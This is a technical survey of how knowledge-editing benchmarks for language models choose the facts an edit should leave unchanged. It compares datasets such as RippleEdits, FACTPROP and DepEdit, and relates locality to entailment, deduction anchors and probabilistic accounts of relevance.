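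Duan and colleagues used S²RKE to compare six editors on three models, repeating each test 30 times. ROME, MEMIT and PMET did much worse when all the edits concerned one subject than when each concerned a different subject. Fine-tuning, MEND and KN (which adjusts individual neurons) showed little difference, but these three were generally less effective editors, so their performance had less room to fall.

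Duan and colleagues tested whether later edits were harming earlier ones by varying whether the first and last edits in a sequence had the same subject. The first edit's score was much lower when both edits had the same subject. The researchers call this effect *related knowledge perturbation*.

The arithmetic of locate-then-edit methods explains why it happens. An edit changes a matrix W so that the subject's vector k produces a chosen output v. Two edits to one subject with the same k therefore require

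Wk = v₁ and Wk = v₂

A matrix can't send one input vector to two different outputs, v₁ and v₂. When an editor makes both changes together by least squares, the best compromise is the average, (v₁ + v₂)/2, which may express neither fact clearly. When it makes them one after the other, the second edit moves the output that expressed the first fact. Duan and colleagues measured the similarity of the two input vectors for pairs of MEMIT edits. When the edits shared a subject, the similarity was close to 1, its maximum, and the first edit succeeded much less often than when the subjects differed.

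FINE-KED's results are similar for unedited facts. Zhang and colleagues edited up to eight facts about a subject at once, then tested the model on another fact about that subject. ROME's relational locality fell sharply as the number of edits grew.

S²RKE's own neighbourhood questions protect facts that share an object with the edited fact. Their answer is the edited fact's old answer, but they can ask about any relation. One edit moves the 2012 Chinese film *Double Xposure* from China to Głogów County in Poland, and one of its protected questions asks for the citizenship of a man named Ping Zhang. This tests whether the edit has made "China" a less likely answer in general, which CounterFact's narrower rule might miss. A shared year, though, is a very weak connection. For an edit to the film's release year, the protected questions ask when two unrelated men died.

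### Questions written by a language model

FINE-KED and S²RKE take their protected facts from databases, but a language model can also supply them. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) uses prompts to extract relations that have the same subject as the edit but don't logically depend on it. For an edit that changes the president of the United States, these include the country's capital, currency, language and continent.

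The FictBio dataset, from *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues, 2026), has 38 realistic updates, such as a new head of state or chief executive, with invented people as the new answers. For each update, Google's Gemini 3 wrote three questions about the same entity. If the update concerned the United Kingdom's head of state, the questions could cover British geography, currency or history.

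The instructions told Gemini not to ask about changes of political personnel, because another edit in the same batch might alter those answers, and to choose common knowledge that an unedited model would probably have. Both rules are reasonable, but they narrow the test. The first excludes questions about a country's other leaders, which would count as hard in FINE-KED. The second excludes obscure facts about the subject, so the score gives little evidence about whether an edit damages them.

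Gemini's questions, three for each of 38 updates, make up only 114 of the 559 in the FictBio locality score. The other 445 are unedited steps from multi-step test questions, such as the home country of a poet from Malawi when the edit concerns Malawi's president. Many of these still share an entity with the edit, but it is their answer rather than their subject.

Gao and colleagues made all 38 edits at once and found that the ranking of editing methods depended heavily on the model. On Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs kept 88.4% of the protected answers and ROME kept 76.3%. On Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, fine-tuning kept 20.1% and ROME kept 78.9%.

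ROME's locality score on Llama 3.1 rose to 88.5% with a prompt to reason step by step, but its success on the edits themselves fell from 91.2% to 28.9%. The prompt seems to have weakened the edits' effect in general, so the higher locality score is hardly evidence in ROME's favour.

### From one shared entity to five hops

A chain of shared entities can also link an edit to facts that have no entity in common with it. Starting from (Eiffel Tower, city, Paris), one such chain is:

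- one hop: (Louvre, city, Paris)
- two hops: (*Mona Lisa*, museum, Louvre)
- three hops: (*Mona Lisa*, painter, Leonardo da Vinci)
- four hops: (Leonardo da Vinci, birthplace, Vinci)
- five hops: (Vinci, country, Italy)

The *hop distance* between two facts is the number of links in the chain that connects them. If damage spreads along these chains, facts a few hops from the edit should be damaged more than facts with no connection to it.

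Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, built FACTPROP, a graph of 100,015 entities and 432,562 facts covering 39 relations. A language model proposed the facts, and an automatic check against Wikidata removed those it could not confirm. They kept only questions with one clear answer, leaving out relations such as "has child", because a model could otherwise switch from one correct answer to another and appear to have forgotten the first.

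Each update replaces a true answer with a plausible false one, such as Lyon for the capital of France. Zhang and colleagues taught it to the model with LoRA, using 150 questions about the new fact, 400 about distant facts and 100 from other domains. The last two groups were there to discourage the model from changing its other answers. They then asked up to 30 questions at each distance from one to five hops, with the same wording before and after the update, and counted only those that the model had answered correctly beforehand. The *flip rate* at distance d is

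flip rate(d) = facts now wrong at distance d / facts right before the update at distance d

The experiments used three Qwen models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 31 billion. Flips occurred at every distance. In one experiment on the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, the flip rate fell from 93.9% at one hop to 79.6% at two, 79.2% at three, 76.3% at four and 74.6% at five.

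FACTPROP concerns fine-tuning, so its results may not apply to ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit. Its LoRA updates change attention matrices that the model uses on every question, whereas those three methods target particular subjects. Zhang and colleagues also used only one training set-up, and acknowledge that other update methods may behave differently.

### Much-referenced answers and similar names

Zhang and colleagues measure a fact's popularity by counting how many facts in the graph point to its answer. The United States is the answer with the highest count. In all four models, connected facts with popular answers flipped more often than those with rare ones, even when the updated fact itself had a rare answer. Updating a popular fact also tended to cause more flips elsewhere, but this pattern was clear only in the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model.

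This result does not necessarily conflict with the usual pattern, in which rare facts are harder for models to learn and retain, because FACTPROP counts only facts that the model answered correctly before the update. Its rare facts are therefore ones the model had already learned.

Popularity itself may not cause the damage. Facts with much-referenced answers often involve certain relations, such as the country of a city or company, and an update about countries may make the model less reliable on all country questions. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the frequency of the relation may contribute and suggest comparisons that control for it. Their measure also correlates only loosely with popularity outside the graph, at 0.41 with how often an entity's name appears in Wikipedia and 0.26 with page views.

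They ruled out confusion between similar names as the main cause. An update about Apple Inc., for example, might disturb a fact about Apple Corps, the Beatles' company, because of the shared word. Across about 139,000 pairs of entities, the correlation between name similarity and whether the fact flipped was only 0.05. Facts flipped more often, 64% of the time, when the names were almost identical, but those pairs made up less than 1% of the total. When they compared only facts at the same distance from the same update, the average correlation was practically zero. This leaves open whether similarity of meaning plays a part, since names that look nothing alike can refer to closely related things.

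### Five-hop flips need a baseline

A flip at five hops does not show that the error travelled along the chain. The update may have made the model worse at answering questions in general, in which case facts with no connection to it would flip too. What matters is the difference:

excess flips(d) = flip rate(d) − flip rate of unconnected facts

If 70% of unconnected facts had flipped in the experiment with the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, the excess among connected facts would be about 24 points at one hop but less than 5 at five hops. Most of the apparent spread would then be general damage.

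Zhang and colleagues recognised the problem and prepared a control set of 50 unrelated questions, chosen outside both the training data and the tested neighbourhoods. They write that stable performance on this set would rule out a general collapse. They explain in the appendix how they chose the questions, but report no score for them. A set of 50 is rather small for the purpose, since a fall of ten points would mean only five more wrong answers.

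Another of their experiments gives some idea of a possible baseline. They trained models on 100 edits at once and tested them on facts that shared no entity with any of the edits. The table lists the flip rates for these facts alongside those for connected facts.

| Experiment | Model | Facts tested | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name-similarity analysis | All four models | One to five hops away | 36% |
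| Name-similarity analysis | Qwen, 9 billion | One to five hops away | 52% |
| Anchoring experiment, no anchors | Qwen, 9 billion | One to five hops away | 80% |
| 100 CounterFact edits | Qwen, 9 billion | No shared entity | 90% |
| 100 CounterFact edits | Gemma, 31 billion | No shared entity | 77% |
| 100 MQuAKE-CF edits | Qwen, 9 billion | No shared entity | 90% |
| 100 MQuAKE-CF edits | Gemma, 31 billion | No shared entity | 9% |

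MQuAKE-CF is another collection of false edits. In three of the four tests without a shared entity, the flip rate is about equal to the highest rate for connected facts. A hundred edits may well do more general damage than the updates in the graph experiments, so we can't just subtract these rates from the others. But they show that this kind of training can make a model lose most of its correct answers to questions that share no entity with the edits. A proper baseline would apply the same updates but test facts from a disconnected part of the graph. Training a model on the same number of questions with their true answers would also help show how many flips come from the training alone.

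The first three rows also appear to contradict each other, with flip rates of 36%, 52% and 80% for facts at the same distances. The choice of model accounts for 16 of the 44 points between the lowest and highest rates. The 36% is an average over four models, which range from 21% for Gemma to 52% for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the 80% comes from that Qwen model alone. Zhang and colleagues don't explain the other 28 points. The anchoring experiment used 30 updates, which may have been more disruptive than those in the larger analysis. Until someone identifies the cause, it is safer to compare flip rates within one experiment than to quote any of them as the typical damage from an update.

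### Anchoring popular facts

The anchoring experiment tests a remedy that Zhang and colleagues call PopAnchor. During training, it penalises the model for changing its answers to a small set of other questions, the *anchors*:

total loss = loss on the new fact + 0.1 × KL divergence on the anchors

Adding 100 anchors with popular answers lowered the average flip rate in the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model from 79.8% to 68.0%. Anchors with rare answers lowered it to 71.6%, and randomly chosen ones to 74.7%. Anchors with popular answers also gave the lowest flip rate in all four tests with 100 edits.

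Rare anchors did better than random ones, though they should have done worst if popular anchors worked best because of their popularity. In the MQuAKE-CF test on Gemma, random anchors raised the flip rate from 9.3% to 35.1%, which suggests that the results depend a good deal on which anchors are chosen.

All the anchors in the FACTPROP experiment came from parts of the graph with no path to the tested facts. Keeping the model's answers on these anchors stable still protected facts near the update. This is easier to explain if much of the damage comes from general drift in the model than if it comes from errors passing between connected facts.

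### The tower's height and its country

FINE-KED's rule would protect both the Eiffel Tower's height and its country, because both facts have the tower as their subject and a relation other than "city". Zhang, Zhou and colleagues argue that a different relation and object make a fact logically independent of the edit, which is true of the height but not of the country. Under their rule, an editor would score lower for changing the tower's country to Italy.

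In a similar case from FINE-KED, an edit changes the birthplace of Christian Atsu, a Ghanaian footballer, to a parish in Stockholm, and the protected fact is his Ghanaian citizenship. A person's birthplace is evidence of their citizenship, though not proof. After the edit with ROME, Llama 3 replied that his citizenship was "currently unknown", which counts as an error even though it might be a sensible response to the new information. Such cases are probably most common among the hard facts, where the edited and protected relations are most alike. A low score on these facts could therefore mean either that the edit damaged the model's knowledge or that the model drew a reasonable conclusion from the edit.

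*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduces a benchmark, RippleEdits, meant to separate facts about a subject that an edit may change from those it should leave alone. For each relation, the benchmark has a hand-made list of other relations that depend on it. If an edit changes someone's mother, for example, the person's siblings, aunts and uncles may change as well. Only relations missing from the list are used to test whether other facts about the same subject stay the same. The list for a building's city would presumably include its country but not its height.

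Editors still do poorly on the same-subject facts that remain. *SUIT* (2025) tested 100 edits to well-known entities and reports that models answered 60% of these questions correctly after AlphaEdit, 50% after its own editor and 22% after MEMIT. MEMIT's edits seem to have gone wrong more generally, since only 13% carried over to another name for the same subject, compared with 100% for the other two editors. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), edited Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models scored between 41% and 65% on the same kind of question. These accuracies were measured only after editing, so some of the wrong answers may concern facts the models did not know beforehand.

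## Facts the edit does not logically imply

Many researchers sort facts by logic instead of by shared entities. They protect a fact unless the edit *entails* a change in it, meaning that the old answer and the new statement cannot both be true. This definition protects the tower's height, the Louvre's city and gold's chemical symbol, but not the tower's country.

### Two ways to misclassify a fact

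An evaluator who sorts facts this way can mistakenly protect a fact that should change, and the benchmark then counts correct propagation as damage. Suppose the ten protected facts for the Rome edit mistakenly include that the tower is in France. An editor that updates the tower's country to Italy and disturbs nothing else scores 90%. A worse editor, which changes the city but leaves the country as France, scores 100%.

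The opposite mistake is to leave out a fact that belongs in the test, which hides damage. An evaluator might drop the question of which company built the tower, reasoning that a tower in Rome could have had an Italian builder. If the edit then made the model name the wrong company, the score wouldn't show it.

### Entailed and neutral facts

Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021), in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, added separate scores for entailed facts and *local neutral* facts, which resemble the edit but are logically independent of it. The first score measures how often the updated model's answers to entailed questions follow from its answer to the edited one. The second measures how often its answers on local neutral facts stay the same. For the statement "A viper is a vertebrate", the entailed fact is "A viper has a brain", and the neutral fact is that a viper is venomous.

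Entailment depends on the direction of the edit. An edit that makes a model classify vipers as vertebrates should also make it answer that they have brains. The opposite edit implies nothing about their brains, since an octopus has a brain but no backbone. Hase and colleagues therefore define entailment by the edit's new answer as well as its subject matter.

The two kinds of fact came from different datasets, so no single edit was tested on both. The entailed facts came from a collection of true-or-false statements, and the neutral ones came from Wikidata. For example, when the edit concerns an award the chemist Mary Good received, a neutral fact is where she studied. One of her honours was a place in the Arkansas Women's Hall of Fame, which makes it more likely that she studied at an Arkansas university but does not entail it.

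Li, Arous and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Dependencies in Fact Editing for Language Models*, tested both in one experiment. Their dataset, DepEdit, contains 530 if-then rules. For example, if a person is from a city, and the city is in a country, then the person is from that country. So if an edit changes Franklin Roosevelt's home city from New York to London, his country should change to the UK.

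The researchers generated about 7,000 candidate rules by looking for relations that link the same three entities. Two paid annotators rated each candidate, and the researchers kept those that both annotators considered certain or likely to be true. They did not require strict entailment because they wanted a model to follow whatever rules its user supplied. But a rule that is only likely to hold will sometimes give the wrong answer, and the benchmark will then penalize a correct model.

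In their main experiment, Li and colleagues edited 20 facts at a time in GPT-2 XL. After editing with MEMIT, the model gave the new answer to 85% of test questions worded the same as the edits, but gave the right new answer to only 0.7% of the implied questions. The figure for implied questions was 12% with MEND, 10% with fine-tuning and 9% for random guesses among the answers in the data. When the answer to an implied question should not have changed, the model edited with MEMIT kept its answer 94% of the time, the same rate as for unrelated facts. Li and colleagues conclude that MEND and MEMIT treat implications as unrelated knowledge. Most of the kept answers must have been wrong, though, because the model had answered fewer than 1% of the implied questions correctly before the update.

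When editing methods propagate edits this little, treating a fact that should change as one that should stay the same hardly affects their scores, because they make almost no correct changes to penalise. This mistake will affect scores more as methods get better at propagating edits.

Language models can draw such inferences when given the premises. BART, trained for the task and with the premises in its prompt, answered 84% of the implied questions. Li and colleagues also worked out the implications outside the model and passed them to the editor as additional edits. With MEMIT, this raised the share of correctly updated implications from 0.7% to 22%, but fewer of the implied answers that should have stayed the same did so (81%, down from 94%).

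### The six tests in RippleEdits

RippleEdits, the benchmark from *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, has a larger set of tests. The paper uses "ripple effects" for the changes that an edit logically requires, while other researchers use the term more broadly. In the paper's main example, the edit adds Nicholas Carminowe to the siblings of the musician Prince.

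| Criterion | Question after the edit | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | Changes to include Prince |
| Compositionality I | What are the professions of Prince's siblings? | Changes to include Carminowe's |
| Compositionality II | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Changes to include Carminowe |
| Subject aliasing | Who are the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson? | Changes to include Carminowe |
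| Preservation | Who is Prince's sibling, other than Carminowe? | Tyka Nelson stays |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | Stays the same |

Only the last two criteria require an answer to stay the same, and preservation applies only to relations that can have several correct answers.

1. Take triples from Wikidata: 2,000 recently changed facts, 1,000 random ones and 1,000 about popular subjects. Use the recent facts as they are, and give the others a false object drawn from the same relation.
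2. For each of 54 relations, take the hand-made list of relations that depend on it, and write a rule for working out each new answer.
3. Apply the rules to the edit to get the logical generalization questions. Use the subject's remaining relations for relation specificity.
4. Join the edited fact to a second Wikidata fact for the two compositionality tests, and look up the subject's aliases and other correct objects for the next two.
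5. Turn each triple into English with a template.

This gives 19 to 27 questions per edit, of which between a fifth and a third test whether a fact stays the same. No question covers facts more than two links from the edit. The creators acknowledge that they don't check, for example, whether changing France's capital leaves Poland's population unchanged. There are too many such facts, and it is unclear how a program could decide which of them an edit should affect.

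They also read 200 of the questions and found that 98.5% were grammatical and all made sense, meaning that the types matched (a person's sibling was a person, not a city). They apparently did not check whether each fact was correctly classed as one that should change or one that should stay.

Before scoring an editor, they discarded failed edits and questions that relied on facts the model could not recall before the edit. For example, if an edit gives someone a new mother, the model must already be able to name her children before the test asks about the person's new siblings. Otherwise, a wrong answer could come from that gap instead of the edit. The filter kept 29% of the questions about recent facts for GPT-2 XL and 87% of those about popular subjects for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. The scores therefore cover only facts a model could already recall, and the questions differ somewhat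 between models.

The study compared three weight editors with a baseline that changes no weights and puts the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that". The table gives the percentage of correct answers for LLaMA.

| Criterion | ROME, recent facts | Prompt, recent facts | ROME, popular subjects | Prompt, popular subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | 16.7 | 59.6 | 22.0 | 57.2 |
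| Compositionality I | 47.8 | 74.8 | 37.4 | 85.1 |
| Compositionality II | 50.0 | 85.0 | 16.2 | 67.6 |
| Subject aliasing | 93.6 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Preservation | 97.6 | 99.5 | 100 | 100 |
| Relation specificity | 59.3 | 77.9 | 20.6 | 78.0 |

In these now-historical models, ROME's edits carried over to another name for the subject but mostly not to the edits' implications. On popular subjects, they also made wrong about four in five of the answers that should stay the same under relation specificity. ROME therefore changed both too little and too much, and an average over all the questions would not distinguish the two faults.

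Among 200 of ROME's wrong answers on LLaMA, failure to pass on the change was the least common error. The model still gave the original answer in 20.5% of cases, declined to answer in 45%, for example by calling the matter unknown, and gave a wrong or irrelevant answer in 34.5%.

### Prince's mother

RippleEdits is inconsistent about whether changing a person's sibling should change their mother. In its example of relation specificity, adding Carminowe as Prince's sibling should leave Prince's mother unchanged. But one example of its hand-written rules infers a person's mother from the mother of that person's sibling. Under that rule, Prince's mother would change to Carminowe's mother.

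An edit that makes Prince and Carminowe brothers requires them to have the same mother, unless they are half-brothers. It doesn't determine whether Prince's mother becomes Carminowe's mother too or Prince gets Carminowe's mother instead. A question about Prince's mother could therefore test for change or for preservation, depending on which facts we choose to keep fixed.

### Choosing which beliefs to hold fixed

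Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *EVEDIT*, make this choice explicit. They treat a model's knowledge as a set K of statements and define three terms:

- The *deductive closure* of a set of statements, written B(…), is everything the set entails.
- The *deduction anchor*, here A, is the part of K that we assume to be true throughout the edit.
- The *editing boundary* is B(A ∪ E), everything that follows from the anchor together with the edit E.

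The model must then give up every statement that the boundary contradicts:

statements to remove = { p in K : not-p is in B(A ∪ E) }

Everything else stays, provided that what remains does not contradict the boundary. This condition is needed because in classical logic a contradiction entails every statement. A contradictory set of beliefs would entail both that the Louvre is in Rome and that it isn't, so no fact would be unrelated to the edit.

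Which facts the Eiffel Tower edit implies depends heavily on the anchor. Suppose the model believes that the tower is in Paris, that it is in France, and that Rome is in Italy. Suppose also that nothing can be in two cities or two countries at once.

| Anchor | What follows once the tower is in Rome | What the model must give up |
|---|---|---|
| Rome is in Italy | The tower is in Italy | The tower is in Paris; the tower is in France |
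| The tower is in France | Rome is in France | The tower is in Paris; Rome is in Italy |
| Nothing | The tower is not in Paris | The tower is in Paris, but the remaining beliefs contradict the edit |
| Every belief that the edit alone does not contradict | A contradiction | Everything |

Most people would choose the first anchor, which protects the fact about Rome's country. The second, which protects the fact about the tower's country, is equally consistent, though it would move the Colosseum and everything else in Rome to France. An evaluator therefore can't list the protected facts before choosing an anchor.

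Liu and colleagues prove that the other two anchors fail for any edit that contradicts some but not all of the model's existing knowledge. With an empty anchor, the model retains both the statement that the tower is in France and the statement that Rome is in Italy, which can't both be true if the tower is in Rome. With the largest anchor, we assume both statements from the start.

They argue that earlier work relied on the two failing anchors without saying so, and cite RippleEdits as the largest example. That description does not quite fit, because RippleEdits does choose anchors, but implicitly, through its rules. One of the benchmark's rules infers something's location from the location of the place that contains it. Applied to the tower, this rule would hold Rome's country fixed and let the tower's country change, which is the first anchor in the table.

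### Replacing the bare fact with an event

Liu and colleagues expected models to become less certain when an edit lacks an anchor. They put a statement such as "A is located near to B", with A and B being cities in different countries, before a question about A's country. The probability of the model's most likely answer fell, and it seemed to fall further in models that reason better. But the statement doesn't contradict the original answer, since a city can be near another country's city, as Copenhagen in Denmark is near Malmö in Sweden. Some loss of certainty may be a sensible response to weak evidence. The experiment also changed only the prompt and left the weights as they were.

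To fix this, they replace the bare fact with a description of an event. They had GPT-3.5 discard CounterFact edits that could not happen in the future and write an event for each of the others. For the Eiffel Tower, the event might be that Italy buys the tower and engineers rebuild it in Rome. This description would establish that the tower is now in Italy and that the 1889 fair took place in Paris, where the tower stood until the sale. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 was generally more certain of its answers to related questions when it had the event instead of the bare fact, though this doesn't show that the answers were correct.

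GPT-3.5 also wrote five questions for each edit, including one whose answer the event leaves undecided, so the correct response is "I don't know". This gives the evaluator a third category, for facts that belong neither with those that should change nor with those that should stay the same.

Liu and colleagues report that their method, Self-Edit, improved factual consistency by more than 55%. Self-Edit has the model write questions and answers about the event, then trains the model on them. However, their consistency score compares the model's output with the edit, so it measures how well the model learned the new information and gives little evidence about facts outside the boundary.

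### Building one set to change and one to preserve

Some recent editing methods use an edit's logical implications when making the edit. *SAKE* (Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues, 2025) defines an edit's scope as its paraphrases and logical implications, and requires the model to behave as before on everything else. GPT-4 or a human expert writes examples of questions in scope, such as one about the US president's son when the edit changes the president. SAKE then intervenes only when the vector for a new question is within a set distance of the centre of the examples' vectors.

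The definition is based on logical implication, but in practice the edit affects whichever questions fall within a set distance of it. An implication with unusual wording could fall outside this limit, and an unrelated question with similar wording could fall inside it. When Scialanga and colleagues widened the limit for 150 CounterFact edits, the model gave the new answer to more paraphrases but preserved its original answers to fewer unrelated questions.

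ChainEdit, also from 2025, uses rule templates to work out which other facts an edit should change. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* says that ChainEdit builds these templates from regularities in Wikidata that a language model also recognises. For example, when the US president changes, one template makes the new president's spouse First Lady. ChainEdit then applies the implied facts along with the original edit.

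The 2026 paper's own method, Joint Neighborhood Optimization (JNO), uses ChainEdit's procedure to build a set of facts to change. Its set to preserve contains independent facts about the same subject, such as the country's capital. The researchers first used these sets to test existing editors on GPT-J, and computed two rates:

positive ripple rate = facts in the change set that now have the right new answer / all facts in the change set

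negative ripple rate = facts in the preserve set that were right before and are wrong now / all facts in the preserve set

ROME had a positive rate of 60% and a negative rate of 66%. AlphaEdit propagated edits better, with a positive rate of 67%, but did more damage, with a negative rate of 71%. The denominator of the negative rate includes any facts that GPT-J got wrong before the edit, so the loss among facts it had answered correctly may have been higher.

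JNO searches jointly for the internal vectors of all the facts in the change set. It penalises large changes to vectors that overlap with those of preserved facts and discourages the new vectors of closely linked facts from moving apart. If the planned vectors do not produce the new answers, JNO does not apply the edit, which happened for 3.7% of requests in the main test. That test applied 839 RippleEdits edits about popular subjects to Llama 3, in batches of ten. All the editors received the additional facts. The table gives their scores in percent.

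| Editor | Logical generalization | Both compositionality tests | Relation specificity | Preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 60.5 | 43.2 | 55.7 | 41.4 |
| AlphaEdit with ChainEdit | 62.7 | 47.5 | 55.6 | 47.3 |
| SAKE | 62.5 | 49.3 | 58.7 | 49.7 |
| JNO without the overlap penalty | 70.8 | 56.3 | 56.1 | 44.6 |
| JNO | 72.1 | 58.2 | 72.4 | 63.8 |

Removing the overlap penalty lowers the last two scores by 16 and 19 points, but the first two by only one or two. An editor can evidently propagate changes well and still do a lot of damage, so testing how well it propagates changes can't replace testing for damage.

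JNO may lead partly because its additional facts resemble those in the benchmark. The researchers used none of the benchmark's questions to build the sets of additional facts, but both rely on rules about Wikidata relations, so the same implied fact could appear in both.

The researchers also had a language model check the sets for 200 edits from each of three benchmarks. For RippleEdits, it accepted 95% of the facts to change and 97% of the facts to preserve. Because each edit has several such facts, 7.5% of the RippleEdits edits still had at least one error or conflict among the checked facts, compared with 13% for zsRE. A language model also helped to build the sets, so the checker may have missed some of the errors that model introduced.

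### Missing rules, exceptions and answers that stay the same

The hand-made lists in RippleEdits can cause both kinds of misclassification. If a list omits a dependent relation, the benchmark treats a fact that should change as one that should stay the same, and if it includes an independent relation, the benchmark leaves out a fact that should stay the same. The benchmark also covers only 54 of Wikidata's thousands of relations.

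Even a good rule can have exceptions. The template for the First Lady works for most US presidents, but James Buchanan never married, and his niece Harriet Lane took the role. After an edit about his presidency, the rule would produce no answer, although a well-informed model could. An evaluator could add the exception by hand, but only if they already knew about it.

Sorting facts by relation can fail even when the rule connecting two relations has no exceptions. Location determines time zone, but the Eiffel Tower's time zone should change only if the edit moves the tower to a place with a different one, such as Tokyo, and not if it moves the tower to Rome. RippleEdits sorts facts by relation, so it would have to treat the time zone the same way for both edits. If its list of relations that an edit can affect left out the time zone, a model that correctly switched to Japanese time after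 the Tokyo edit would lose marks. If the list included it, a model could pass the Rome edit's propagation question by leaving its answer unchanged.

It would be better to work out the correct answer for each edit and to report separately the questions whose answer stays the same. To test whether the time zone follows the city in the edited model, an evaluator can also make the Tokyo edit. If the answer switches to Japanese time, the model has probably linked the two facts, and its unchanged answer after the Rome edit is more likely to be a correct inference than a failure of the edit to spread.

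## Facts whose probability the edit should not change

An edit can make another fact more or less likely without settling it. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase et al., 2024) gives an example in which an edit teaches a model that a newly discovered species is a vertebrate. The edit doesn't establish whether the species is venomous, but if venom is more common among invertebrates, the model should now consider it less likely that the species is venomous.

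A definition based on entailment would count the answer about venom as unrelated, because the edit does not contradict it. A stricter definition counts a fact as unrelated only if learning the edit should not change the fact's probability.

### Relevance as a change in probability

Philosophers call the probability that an agent gives to a statement its *credence*. Write P(C) for the credence in a fact C, and P(C | E) for the credence in C after learning the edited statement E. Gardenfors (1991), in *Belief Revision and Relevance*, gives the traditional definition:

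E is irrelevant to C if P(C | E) = P(C)

He argued that someone who accepts a new statement should keep every belief to which that statement is irrelevant. This principle closely resembles locality, and he needed a definition of irrelevance for it.

For example, suppose an agent thinks the new species has a 10% chance of being a vertebrate, and that 5% of vertebrates and 15% of invertebrates are venomous. (These figures are illustrative.) Its credence that the species is venomous is 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 15%, or 14%, before the edit, and 5% once the edit makes it believe the species is a vertebrate. The most probable answer is "no" both times, so only a test that compares probabilities would detect the change. If the protected set included this fact, such a test would count a correct update as damage.

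For a familiar animal, the same two properties can be practically independent, because whether one bears on the other depends on what the model has already learned about the animal. The 2021 study *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* treated a viper's venom as neutral when the edit concerned whether vipers are vertebrates. That seems reasonable, since a model trained on many texts about snakebites gains almost no information about the venom from learning that vipers are vertebrates.

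Under the traditional definition, the Eiffel Tower's time zone is irrelevant to the Rome edit because Paris and Rome keep the same time. Gardenfors recounts that John Maynard Keynes objected to results of this kind in 1921. Keynes thought evidence should count as relevant even when one part of it raises a probability and another part lowers it by the same amount. In the Rome edit, learning only that the tower is not in Paris makes Central European Time less likely, and learning that the tower is in Rome makes that time zone likely again.

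Keynes proposed that E is relevant to C whenever anything that follows from E would change the probability of C. Unfortunately, this makes almost every statement relevant to every other, as Rudolf Carnap showed. "The tower is in Rome" implies the weaker statement "The tower is in Rome or the symbol for gold is Au". If C is the fact about gold, then

P(C | E or C) = P(C) / P(E or C)

This is higher than P(C) unless the agent was already certain of the weaker statement, so moving the Eiffel Tower counts as relevant to the symbol for gold under Keynes's rule.

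Gardenfors's own amendment is less drastic. For E to count as irrelevant to C, he also requires that every B that is now irrelevant to C remain irrelevant after the agent learns E. Let B be the statement that Italy has abandoned Central European Time. B has practically no bearing on the tower's time zone while the tower is in Paris, but determines it once the tower is in Rome. The amended definition therefore counts the time zone as related to the edit, although its probability stays the same. An evaluator can't check every B, but can try a few plausible ones.

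Deliberately false edits cause a different problem. P(C | E) is the probability that C and E are both true, divided by the probability of E. If an agent is certain that the tower is in Paris, it gives E a probability of zero and the ratio is undefined. If the agent is almost certain, the ratio depends on how it divides a tiny probability among the ways the tower could be in Rome. Two models could agree on nearly everything about the tower and still divide that probability very differently.

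### Why one list may not suit every model

The critique by Hase and colleagues supports an argument against using the same protected set for all models, although they do not draw a conclusion about protected sets themselves.

1. A fact is unrelated to an edit if learning the edit should leave a rational agent's credence in the fact unchanged.
2. How far a credence should move depends on the agent's background beliefs.
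3. Language models differ in their background beliefs.
4. Therefore, no single list of unrelated facts is right for every model.

The first premise is that an edited model should be held to the standard of rational belief. Hase and colleagues use the Bayesian version of that standard, citing the argument that Bayesian agents do systematically better in prediction games such as betting. That argument doesn't apply if a company only wants to keep the answers it has already tested, as De Cao and colleagues supposed, because its protected set is then a list of requirements.

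For the second premise, Hase and colleagues use the philosopher Carl Hempel's raven paradox. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "Everything that is not black is not a raven", so a green apple is evidence that all ravens are black. Two people can both reason correctly and still disagree about how strong this evidence is, because its strength depends on how many objects they think remain unseen. If every raven seen so far was black, someone who thinks only one object in the world remains unseen, and then learns that it is a green apple, can be certain that all ravens are black, while someone who thinks billions of objects remain unseen learns almost nothing from the apple.

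The third premise is plausible but too weak to support the conclusion. Models trained on different texts surely differ in some of their beliefs, but two models that disagree about medieval history could still share the same list of unrelated facts for an edit about the Eiffel Tower. The conclusion follows only if the models differ in beliefs that bear on the facts under test. Hase and colleagues knew of no earlier editing study that had taken a model's background beliefs into account, so there was little evidence either way.

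A single model may not have one set of background beliefs. Some researchers think language models simulate the many writers whose text they learned from. On that view, the model's beliefs vary with the writer it is imitating, so a protected set could be right in one context and wrong in another.

### The 1889 fair in two models

The host city of the 1889 fair, fact (g) in the Eiffel Tower example, shows how the argument could apply to an ordinary benchmark question. Placing the tower in Rome is consistent with several histories, and a model's answer about the fair should depend on the probability it assigns to each. The table gives invented probabilities for two models after the edit.

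| History of the tower | Host city of the fair | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers moved it to Rome after the fair | Paris | 85% | 15% |
| It always stood in Rome, and the fair took place there | Rome | 5% | 70% |
| It always stood in Rome, but the fair took place in Paris | Paris | 10% | 15% |

After the edit, Model A should give Paris a probability of 95%, and Model B should give it 30%. If both started at 99%, the fair's location is almost unrelated to the edit for Model A but clearly related for Model B. A benchmark that requires this probability to stay the same would penalise Model B for a change that correctly follows from its other probabilities.

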